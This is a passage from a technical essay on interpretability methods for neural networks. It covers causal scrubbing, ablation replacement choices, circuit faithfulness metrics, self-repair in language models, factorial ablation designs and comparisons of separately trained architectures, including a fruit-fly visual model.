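An interchange intervention usually changes the model's answer, and the researcher checks whether it changed as predicted. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) instead tests a hypothesis by making every replacement that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is true, then checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

Under H1, if the model is run on (1, 2, 3) and the value at L is replaced with the value from another input whose first two numbers add up to 3, the output should not change. For example, with the value from (2, 1, 9), the output should still be 6. If L actually held *b* + *c*, the output would be 1 + 1 + 9 = 11.

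Causal scrubbing applies this idea to the whole network at once:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and start at the network's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the output and matters under the hypothesis, draw another input on which the corresponding high-level variable has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the components that do not matter under the hypothesis, draw one input with no restriction and take all their activations from it.
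4. Move back to whatever feeds each important component and repeat steps 2 and 3, until nothing remains but inputs.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork and record the loss, a measure of error. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average.

Redwood Research converts the average loss into a percentage of performance recovered, where 100 per cent is the intact network's loss and 0 per cent is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

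One test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis consisted of three claims. Claim 1 was that three heads pass the important information to the output, with each head checking a specified property, such as whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. Claim 2 covered how two of these heads obtain their information, and claim 3 covered how the third does. Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88 per cent of performance, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84 per cent, and all three recovered 72 per cent.

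Splitting the hypothesis shows that neither claim 2 nor claim 3 alone accounts for the whole shortfall. It also shows how much the score depends on the hypothesis's level of detail. A more specific hypothesis implies that more replacements are harmless, so scrubbing makes more of them, and each one could lower the score. A researcher who compared the full hypothesis, at 72 per cent, with a vaguer rival at 88 per cent would be penalising the full hypothesis for being more specific.

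Redwood Research also tested induction in a two-layer transformer, using web text on which induction was likely to help. The simple account, with one head in each layer, recovered 35 per cent. The researchers then allowed the second-layer head to match on three consecutive tokens, let its query and value use more of the first layer's output, and treated separately three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised account recovered 86 per cent.

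The simple account clearly leaves out much of what this network does, but it is less clear that the revisions are the right ones. Each revision lets more information through and so rules out some replacements, which would tend to raise the score whether or not the revision is correct. Other additions might have helped as much, as with catchment models that grow one part at a time.

One of the researchers has since written that the work's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field a few months later. The researcher still thinks the metric is the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin", and believes nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models.

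### What scrubbing can miss

Like interchange interventions, scrubbing cannot separate features that always occur together in the data. It also cannot test a part of the hypothesis if the dataset has no other input with the required value to use as a replacement.

Errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a network answers easy yes-or-no questions correctly and guesses at hard ones from their first letter, getting half of them right, and someone proposes that it guesses from the question's length instead. Scrubbing would replace each hard question with another of the same length, which would change many of the guesses. But about as many would go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so average accuracy would hardly change and the false hypothesis would score almost as well as a true one. Comparing the outputs question by question would show that the hypothesis is false.

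Redwood Research describes a related problem with components that suppress a rule of thumb where it does not apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, these components only hurt performance. Leaving them out of the hypothesis therefore makes the scrubbed network perform better, which can hide a gap elsewhere in the explanation.

The hypothesis that one component sorts a list can pass a test whichever sorting method the network uses. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* explains that a researcher can test for a particular method by breaking it into several steps. A step-by-step account of quicksort would then fail on a network that uses mergesort.

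Scrubbing's most serious limitation for choosing between rivals is that it tests one hypothesis at a time, using replacements specific to that hypothesis. With the input (1, 2, 3), H1 allows the value at L to come from (2, 1, 9), while H2 allows it to come from (7, 4, 1), because 4 + 1 equals 2 + 3. The scores for H1 and H2 therefore come from different experiments, and one may be higher only because its replacements were easier. A direct comparison needs the same swap for both, chosen because they predict different results. Scrubbing is more useful afterwards, to check how much the surviving hypothesis has left out.

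### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, approach the problem from neuroscience, where researchers have long had to infer mechanisms from recordings and lesions. They begin with a general caution that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. They then set out five steps:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a head or a direction, as a hypothesis.
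2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Work out how the roles depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and separately trained networks, and reconsider the choice of unit if necessary.

The choice between rival explanations most often depends on the third step. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate loss of song doesn't reliably show what the region itself does. Similarly, when a researcher ablates an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

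They advise stating the operation that the component supposedly performs and deriving several predictions from it, including where the effect of an intervention should appear, which later quantities should change and by how much, and which should stay the same. Testing these predictions checks more than the formal methods do, because interchange-intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing, as described here, check only the final output. Under H1, swapping L should change the total at a later location by the difference between the two values of *a* + *b* and leave the network's record of *c* unchanged. Checking those intermediate values would give direct evidence for or against the fourth claim in H1, that a later part of the network adds *c* to the value in L.

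The first and fifth steps concern the choice of L, which the formal methods take as given. A researcher has to choose L before computing any score, and a poor score may mean only that L was the wrong kind of unit. However, Hu and colleagues offer no formula or threshold, so their steps help a researcher decide what to test but not how to score the result.

For the fourth step, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. Each half of the brain shows preparatory activity, and neuroscientists wanted to know whether the two halves maintain it independently. When they briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So the two halves were partly redundant, and each could restore the other. A network that kept two copies of *a* + *b* could mislead a researcher in the same way.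 Swapping L alone might leave the answer at 6, suggesting that the network doesn't use L. The researcher would have to swap both copies together to see that it does.

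## Choosing and combining ablations

An ablation compares the intact network with one that contains a particular replacement value, and different replacements can give very different results for the same attention head. The result also depends on which other parts of the network still work, as in the network with two copies of *a* + *b*.

### What to put in the component's place

Suppose a head's output is always either 4 or 6. The constant part, 5, makes the network produce a name as the next word, and the +1 or −1 determines which of two names it produces. Setting the output to 0 removes both parts. Setting it to 5 removes only the choice between the names. Copying the output from a randomly chosen input gives 4 or 6, which produces the wrong name about half the time.

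Researchers mostly choose among six replacements:

| Replacement | Question | Information left in | Abnormal states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the network need any of this output? | None | Often, because zero may be far from anything the component produces |
| Mean over the test inputs | Does it need the part that varies between these inputs? | Whatever these inputs have in common | Sometimes, because an average may be a value that never occurs, like 5 above |
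| Mean over a held-out set | Does it need anything that the held-out inputs do not all share? | Whatever the held-out inputs have in common | Sometimes, for the same reason |
| Resampled from a random input | Does it need the value that belongs to this input? | Whatever the inputs have in common, plus false details | The value is normal but may clash with other components |
| Counterfactual, from a matched input with one fact changed | Does it need this particular fact? | Everything the two inputs share | Seldom, if the match is close |
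| Optimised constant | How well could the network do without input-specific information from this component? | At most what the inputs have in common | Less often, because the search avoids harmful values |

Much of the evidence about these choices comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues attributed this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads, including three "name movers" that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. To test the circuit, they replaced activations outside it with their means over a separate set of prompts, each containing three different names. A name should also come next in those prompts, so the means preserve that information. But because the prompts contain no repeated name, the means don't indicate that John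 has already appeared twice, whereas means over ordinary IOI prompts would.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the network was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with what other components supply and produce states that never arose in training. Only deletion shows how much the component matters. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

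$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(N_{A\leftarrow a}(x),\,N(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *N*(*x*) is the intact network's output on input *x*, *N* with the subscript *A* ← *a* is its output when component *A* is set to *a*, and ℒ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement chosen without reference to the input gives a lower average ℒ than the best constant, because the average ℒ for a random replacement is a weighted average of the values for individual constants.

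For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 89 per cent as much as counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation therefore came much closer to the minimum damage than the other three did. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, zero ablation exaggerated the typical component's importance about ninefold.

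However, testing a circuit means fitting one of these constants for every component outside it. The constants contain no information about a particular prompt, but they might make the remaining components work better than they do in the intact network, much as calibration can compensate for a wrong equation in a catchment model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits the constants on one set of prompts and stops when the error on another set stops falling. This guards against constants that suit only the training prompts, but the constants could still compensate for errors in the circuit.

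### How much the choice changes the result

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) made an early systematic comparison. One test examined where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Earlier researchers had added random noise to the subject's tokens, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. Restoring MLP blocks in the early-to-middle layers had the strongest effect. Zhang and Nanda repeated this on 145 pairs of prompts, once with noise and once with a substitute subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with the substitute.

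Zhang and Nanda suspected that the noise was disrupting the network's machinery as well as removing the fact, and they tested this on the IOI task. The name movers normally give 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the attention followed the swap, but when they added noise, it split, with 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought back the full preference for the correct name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. They recommend using a substitute instead of noise wherever a good one exists.

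Zhang and Nanda's results also depended on which names they changed. They missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every method when they changed the other two names instead.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested circuits that other researchers had published. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent for the IOI circuit. This score compares how strongly the circuit and the full network prefer the correct name to the wrong one, measured in logits, the raw scores that a network assigns to possible next tokens. Miller and colleagues made small, reasonable changes to the test and got scores above 100 per cent and below zero. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections gave higher scores than ablating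 whole heads, probably because it disturbs the network less. Ablating a connection changes what one later component receives from a head, while ablating the head changes what all later components receive from it.

The score even depended on whether the averaging was done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full network's output for the right name exceeds its output for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit's does so by 3 and by 2. The average differences are equal, so the circuit scores 100 per cent, even though it matches the network on neither prompt. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely from prompt to prompt.

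Different ablations can also define different circuits. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both results are correct, so two researchers who disagree about whether a component belongs to a circuit may still agree about how the network works.

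Since then, researchers have increasingly checked their results against a second kind of ablation, and the outcomes vary. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a case in which the choice of ablation made no difference. The prompts contained sums whose answers were all one too high, and the model continued the pattern. Ablating certain heads restored ordinary addition with 100 per cent accuracy, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt.

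*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports the opposite. It found circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions using corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit scored 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B but 0.00 in the larger Llama-3.2-3B at the same size setting. The sensitivity seems to increase with the share of the network ablated. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) is more reassuring. In its models of protein sequences, the choice of counterfactual input affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism it revealed.

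*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation, though it acknowledges that this is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. It reports that mean ablation yields much more complete circuits than patching does. That makes sense if the patches come from matched inputs, because patching then preserves whatever the two inputs share, and the circuit doesn't need to supply it.

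Researchers comparing rival explanations should therefore choose the replacement that suits the claim before seeing any results, then repeat the test with a different one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses both zero and mean ablation. If the better-supported explanation changes with the replacement, the experiment is inconclusive.

### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

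*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts the tests for sufficiency and necessity on one scale, as faithfulness and completeness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(N\setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is average performance, *N* is the intact network, *C* is the circuit with everything else ablated, *N*∖*C* is the network with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

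Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different results. If a network has two routes to an answer, either route is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. If it has a single route with two steps, it needs both steps, and neither is enough alone.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits for sufficiency and necessity. For sufficiency, they checked whether the circuit and the full network were equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. For necessity, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining network's performance was statistically independent of the full network's. Two circuits from small models with hand-coded programs passed both tests. A circuit for induction passed only the necessity test, so the network apparently cannot do the task without it, but the circuit alone does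 not match the network. The circuits for IOI and two other tasks failed both tests. Passing meant only that Shi and colleagues found no significant discrepancy, and a test with fewer inputs is less likely to detect one.

The direction of patching matters for the same reason. If either of two routes can produce the answer, restoring one during a corrupted run brings the answer back, but ablating one during a normal run leaves the answer unchanged. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads by removal and by patching in both directions.

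A circuit can also be necessary as a whole even when few of its connections are necessary individually. *Circuit Condensation* describes retraining networks so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. On the IOI task, cutting all the connections in the resulting circuit lowered accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Yet only 15 per cent of the circuit's connections mattered when cut individually. In circuits from networks that had not been retrained this way, typically none did.

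### Removing two components together

Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.90, and a researcher ablates components A and B separately and then together.

| | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **A intact** | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| **A ablated** | 0.88 | 0.40 |

Someone who ablated one component at a time would see drops of 0.02 and 0.03 and probably conclude that neither matters much. Together, though, they account for a drop of 0.50. The single drops add up to 0.05, and the remaining 0.45 is the interaction. If *D* is the drop in accuracy after an ablation,

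$$I(A,B) = D(AB) - D(A) - D(B) = 0.50 - 0.02 - 0.03 = 0.45$$

The same table shows that a circuit can be nearly sufficient but hardly necessary. Suppose A and B are the only components in question, so that accuracy is 0.40 with everything ablated. A circuit consisting of A alone then has a faithfulness of (0.87 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.94, so it performs almost as well as the full network. Its completeness is (0.88 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.96, so the network also performs almost as well without it.

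If A and B were instead two steps of a single route, ablating either would cause the full 0.50 drop and ablating both would cause no further drop, so the interaction would be −0.50. The sign of the interaction can therefore help a researcher choose between the hypotheses of two parallel routes and a single chain.

The measure of performance can create an interaction where the mechanism has none. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 3 higher than its nearest rival's, and A and B each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing only one of them reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right. Removing both reduces it to −1, so the answer is wrong. The contributions are additive, but accuracy shows a large interaction because it depends only on whether the lead is positive. Measuring the logits too would reveal this.

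The mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016), used the same two-by-two design. Silencing the motor area in one hemisphere while the mouse waits can bias its choice of movement towards that side, according to *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, so the area clearly affects the behaviour. Three hypotheses about how the two hemispheres maintain the plan predict different patterns:

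| Hypothesis | One hemisphere briefly silenced | Both briefly silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Each maintains its activity alone | It may or may not recover | Same outcome as for one |
| Each needs the other | Both lose their activity | Both lose their activity |
| Either can maintain the activity and restore the other | The silenced one recovers | Neither recovers |

The results matched the last hypothesis. Silencing one hemisphere would not have been enough to show this, because a motor circuit could recover without help from the other hemisphere. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* describes a simulated circuit of cortex and thalamus whose activity also recovers after silencing, at least in the respects that would affect the coming movement. Silencing both hemispheres together provided the evidence against independent recovery in the mice.

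### Self-repair in language models

Language models often compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

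For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation could also damage whatever depends on the layer. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some MLP blocks that normally reduced the answer's logit reduced it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it.

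Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

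Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair comes from a step that researchers often ignore. Before producing its output, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head in the last layer

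$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for its removal. Zero ablation tends to change the divisor most. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding it, or holding the divisor fixed during the ablation.

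Other apparent repairs may occur because a later component stops correcting an earlier one once the earlier one is ablated. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the first lowers the logit by only 0.3. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, even without ablation. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often pushed in the direction the missing layer would have, though they warn that this could be a separate kind of self-repair. This mechanism cannot account for all self-repair, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without this cancellation, and it is also where researchers have best documented backup heads.

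A small drop after an ablation could therefore mean that the component is irrelevant, that another component has replaced it, or that rescaling has hidden its contribution. A researcher can begin to distinguish these cases by repeating the ablation with later components fixed at their normal outputs, and again with only the rescaling divisor fixed. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem when the only goal is to identify a circuit's components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and would stand out even after partial repair. This is less helpful when two hypotheses differ over a minor component, or over how much each of two routes contributes.

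### Designs for more than two components

The formula for an interaction extends to any set *T* of components:

$$I(T) = \sum_{S\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, D(S)$$

The sum runs over every subset *S* of *T*, |*S*| is the number of components in *S*, and the drop for the empty set is zero. For three components, the sum is the joint drop plus the three single drops, minus the three pairwise drops. The result is the part of the joint drop that no single component or pair explains.

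A full factorial design tests every combination of ablations, which takes 2ᵏ versions of the network for *k* components. That is 1,024 versions for ten components and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Testing only the pairs of heads would still take 10,296 versions.

Statisticians save effort with fractional factorial designs, which test only selected combinations, but these designs can give badly wrong results when components are redundant. If the earlier example also had a component C that does nothing, we might test only the intact network and the three versions with exactly two components ablated. The accuracies would be 0.90 for the intact network, 0.40 without A and B, 0.88 without A and C, and 0.87 without B and C. The two versions without C average 0.875, and the two with C average 0.65. Removing C would seem to raise accuracy by 0.225 because the design cannot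 distinguish C's effect from the interaction between A and B.

Testing a larger fraction of the combinations avoids this mistake. With five components, a suitable choice of 16 of the 32 combinations lets you estimate each component's individual effect and every pairwise interaction separately, as long as interactions among three or more components are negligible. That assumption fails if three of the components are interchangeable copies of one another.

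In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of evaluations by starting with components already known to be important. They ablate that set, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. In the two-by-two example, ablating B has an effect of 0.03 while A is intact and 0.48 once A is ablated. The increase, 0.45, is the interaction. If the starting set has several members, the change in a component's effect includes its interactions with all of them, so researchers don't have to test each interaction separately. Testing the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the name movers takes 284 evaluations.

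In Gong and colleagues' IOI experiment, ablating the three name movers changed the network's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations. They then tested how well their method could find those eight heads. Given a documented backup and a randomly chosen other head, it ranked the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best standard attribution method they tried on the intact network and 50 per cent for guessing. When they started by ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, their method's figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

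They also ablated the name movers while holding the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, which prevented those heads from compensating. The preference for the correct name fell sharply, as expected if these heads carry out the repair. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact network, a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its local influence on the output and the effect of ablating it alone. A researcher can expose the backup only by removing something else, and must already know which components to remove.

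## Comparing separately trained models that differ in structure

Ablation removes a component from a network whose other parts adapted to it during training, and a previously inactive component can take over its function and hide the effect of removing it. A researcher can instead train one network with the component and another without it, then compare the two. Researchers have done this with whole layers, with output heads, and with the attention in small networks that learn modular addition.

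Unlike ablation, this comparison shows what a structure makes possible, or how likely training is to reach a particular solution, but not how any one network works. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025), networks read a list of pairs such as A 6, I 9, C 7, then a letter such as C, and had to answer 7. A two-layer transformer learned the task, while a one-layer transformer did no better than guessing. A one-layer Mamba, a recurrent network that reads its input in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, also learned the task, with no clear sign of induction heads forming. The task therefore does not require an induction circuit, though the two-layer transformer may still use one.

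Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used both tests on a small transformer with eight heads in its second layer, many of which became induction heads. Ablating the strongest head after training lowered accuracy by only about 1 per cent, because the other heads compensated. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one. All eight networks learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the original. A single head is therefore enough for the task, even though a network trained with all eight uses several.

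### What to match and what to vary

Two separately trained networks can easily differ in more than the structure under study. The main confounds are these:

| Difference | How it can look like an effect of structure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The network with the extra component fits better because it is larger | Spend the same number of parameters on something else, and also vary the size |
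| Data split | One network has already trained on some of the test examples | Use one split, and test on examples that neither network has seen |
| Training budget | Training stops before the slower learner catches up | Train both until their scores level off, and compare the whole learning curves |
| Tuning effort | The training settings happen to suit one of the structures | Search the same wide range of settings for each |
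| Random seeds | One network had a lucky start | Train many copies of each and report the spread |
| Output layer | The layer that produces the answer does part of the work, or gives the rest of the network a better training signal | Keep it the same, or vary it separately |

Researchers often can't match the models in every other respect. Adding a component adds parameters, and shrinking the rest of the network to compensate changes something else. The researcher then has to vary the size and check whether the result holds.

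Training different architectures with identical settings can put one at a disadvantage, which is easy to miss because identical settings seem fair. Earlier researchers concluded that recurrent networks could solve the recall task only if their running summary was roughly as large as the input was long. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched more finely over the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and found that Mamba succeeded only within a narrow range that the earlier search could miss. Transformers worked over a wide range, so the coarse search had put only the recurrent networks at a disadvantage. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), by contrast, the ranking of the architectures stayed mostly the same across a tenfold range of learning rates.

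Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured how much the effect of one structural change depends on tuning. They built recurrent networks with about 29,000 parameters and equal memory, and changed one element at a time, including a short convolution that lets each position mix in information from the three positions before it and adds about 500 parameters. With the same learning rate for both versions, the convolution raised one network's accuracy at recalling 32 pairs from 0.52 to 0.98. With the best learning rate for each version, accuracy was 0.87 without the convolution and 1.00 with it, so the effect shrank from 0.47 to 0.13. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a claim about what the structure can do. In a second family of networks, tuning hardly helped the version without the convolution.

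Those experiments also exposed a flaw in comparisons of whole architectures. Researchers had compared Mamba, which includes a convolution, with recurrent networks that had none, so some of the difference they attributed to the recurrence was due to the convolution. The MOPEX contest had a similar problem, because its catchment models differed in several ways at once. The effects also interact, since a more elaborate rule for updating the memory improved accuracy by about 0.3 without the convolution but by only 0.03 with it.

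The number of seeds matters most when training either succeeds or fails outright. With three seeds per version, letting older memories fade appeared to lower accuracy by 0.32 in Boesch and Wee's results. With 20 seeds, the difference was 0.04, well within the range expected by chance. Only 4 of the 20 networks without fading had solved the task, so an average over three depended heavily on luck. In such cases, the proportion of networks that succeed is more informative than the average accuracy.

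A network may fail to learn a task because of how it was trained, rather than because of a limit in its structure. In another of Boesch and Wee's tasks, the networks saw four pairs, then a stretch of irrelevant tokens, then the question. Every recurrent network scored at chance. Boesch and Wee then varied the length of the irrelevant stretch during training, and 7 of 10 copies with the same architecture succeeded.

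The output layer is the least obvious confound. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained language models with and without a copy head, a second output that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. They used identical settings for both. In their smallest models, the copy head improved results by 15 to 40 times the standard deviation between seeds. Models whose attention already covered the whole text also improved, so access to distant tokens cannot fully explain the gain.

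Models with a copy head also became better at predicting tokens they did not copy, which suggests that poor copying in ordinary models does not fully explain the gain. Godey and Artzi attribute most of it to the training signal. An ordinary output layer compresses the error signal before it reaches the rest of the network, and the copy head provides a second, less compressed path. The models with a copy head also relied on fewer induction heads, so changing the output altered what the earlier layers learned.

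### A fly's wiring against ordinary networks

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compares artificial networks with flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system, and several of these confounds occur together in that comparison. The wiring of flyvis follows the connectome, a map of the neurons in the fly's brain and the connections between them. The model has 64 cell types repeated across 721 columns, or about 45,000 neurons, but cells of the same type share parameters, so the network itself has only 734 trained parameters. A separate decoder with 7,427 parameters uses the network's activity to estimate motion in a film. The developers of flyvis released 50 trained copies of the model.

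Dhawan wanted to know whether the fly's wiring leads to behaviour that ordinary networks lack. For comparison, he trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, on the same task. He used three sizes with five seeds each, and the smallest networks had exactly as many parameters as flyvis and its decoder together.

In one test, Dhawan searched for the smallest change in brightness, anywhere in a film of moving stripes, that made each model's estimate of the direction of motion wrong by more than 90 degrees. The table gives the median size of that change as a fraction of the stripes' contrast.

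| Model | Parameters | Stripes at contrast 0.5 | Stripes at contrast 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flyvis | 8,161 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Small convolutional network | 8,161 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Medium convolutional network | 50,002 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Large convolutional network | 988,418 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Fooling flyvis took about twice the disturbance needed to fool a convolutional network of equal size. From that comparison alone, a researcher might have concluded that the fly's wiring doubled the model's robustness. Larger convolutional networks closed most of the gap at contrast 0.25 and a little under half of it at 0.5. With fainter stripes, the largest network needed a bigger disturbance than flyvis, though that result rests on two seeds. Flyvis kept an advantage at full contrast, where no disturbance within the permitted range fooled any of the ten copies tested, while three of six convolutional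 networks failed.

Any advantage that remains could come from something other than the wiring. Flyvis also differs from the convolutional networks in its recurrence, decoder, learned time constants and scheme for sharing parameters, and it trained for 250,000 steps against their 30,000. The released package does not record which film scenes flyvis trained on, but the best reconstruction includes 11 of the 16 sequences that Dhawan used to compare the models' accuracy on the original task. Dhawan therefore treats the result as a difference between families of models. Isolating the effect of the wiring would require retraining flyvis with its connections shuffled and everything else unchanged.

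A test with a visual illusion gave a similar result. If a moving pattern swaps light and dark at each step, flies respond as though it were moving backwards. Under the most favourable conditions, 46 of the 50 copies of flyvis also output backward motion. But all five small and all five medium convolutional networks did too under some conditions, so reproducing the illusion is not evidence that flyvis uses the fly's mechanism.

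Dhawan then studied flyvis from the inside. In ten copies, he ablated each of the 604 classes of connection, where a class contains all the connections from one cell type to another. He used the measured effects to check attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates ablation effects from gradients, meaning the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes. For zero ablation and for replacement with a mean, the estimates are

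$$\hat e_j^{\,\text{zero}} = w_j\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j}, \qquad \hat e_j^{\,\text{mean}} = w_j\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \langle \nabla_x M,\; r_j\rangle$$

where *M* is the behaviour, *w*ⱼ is the strength of connection class *j*, *x* is the input current to the neurons and *r*ⱼ is the current that the experimenter puts in place of the original. The second formula subtracts the estimated effect of the replacement. When Dhawan replaced each current with its mean over other films, the estimates made for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects. The estimates made for zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.126 with the same effects. Both sets ranked the important connections highly, but the sizes of the estimated effects were reliable only for the replacement they were made for. Even among the most important connections, the correlation was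 0.783 for the matched estimates and 0.132 for the others. The mismatch would matter a great deal to someone testing hypotheses that predict how large each effect should be.

The 50 copies can also be used to test how far a fixed structure determines the mechanism. Dhawan looked for a small circuit that would preserve the function of T4 and T5, the cells that detect the direction of motion. His search began with 21 cell types and added others one at a time. It succeeded if at least six of the eight subtypes of T4 and T5 kept roughly their usual preferred direction and at least half of their usual selectivity for it. It succeeded within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 copies. One cell type, Mi1, appeared in all 25 circuits, but the other members varied.

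Silencing T4 and T5 had equally uneven effects. Afterwards, 40 copies reproduced their normal output on at most two of eight test films, but two copies still did so on six. A mechanism found in one copy may therefore be absent from another, even though they share the same wiring. However, the figure of 25 is approximate, because a search that adds one type at a time can miss a circuit that exists, and the criterion was lenient. When Dhawan also required the cells to respond with roughly normal strength, only two of the six circuits he checked still passed.

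### One to five stores in 513 catchments

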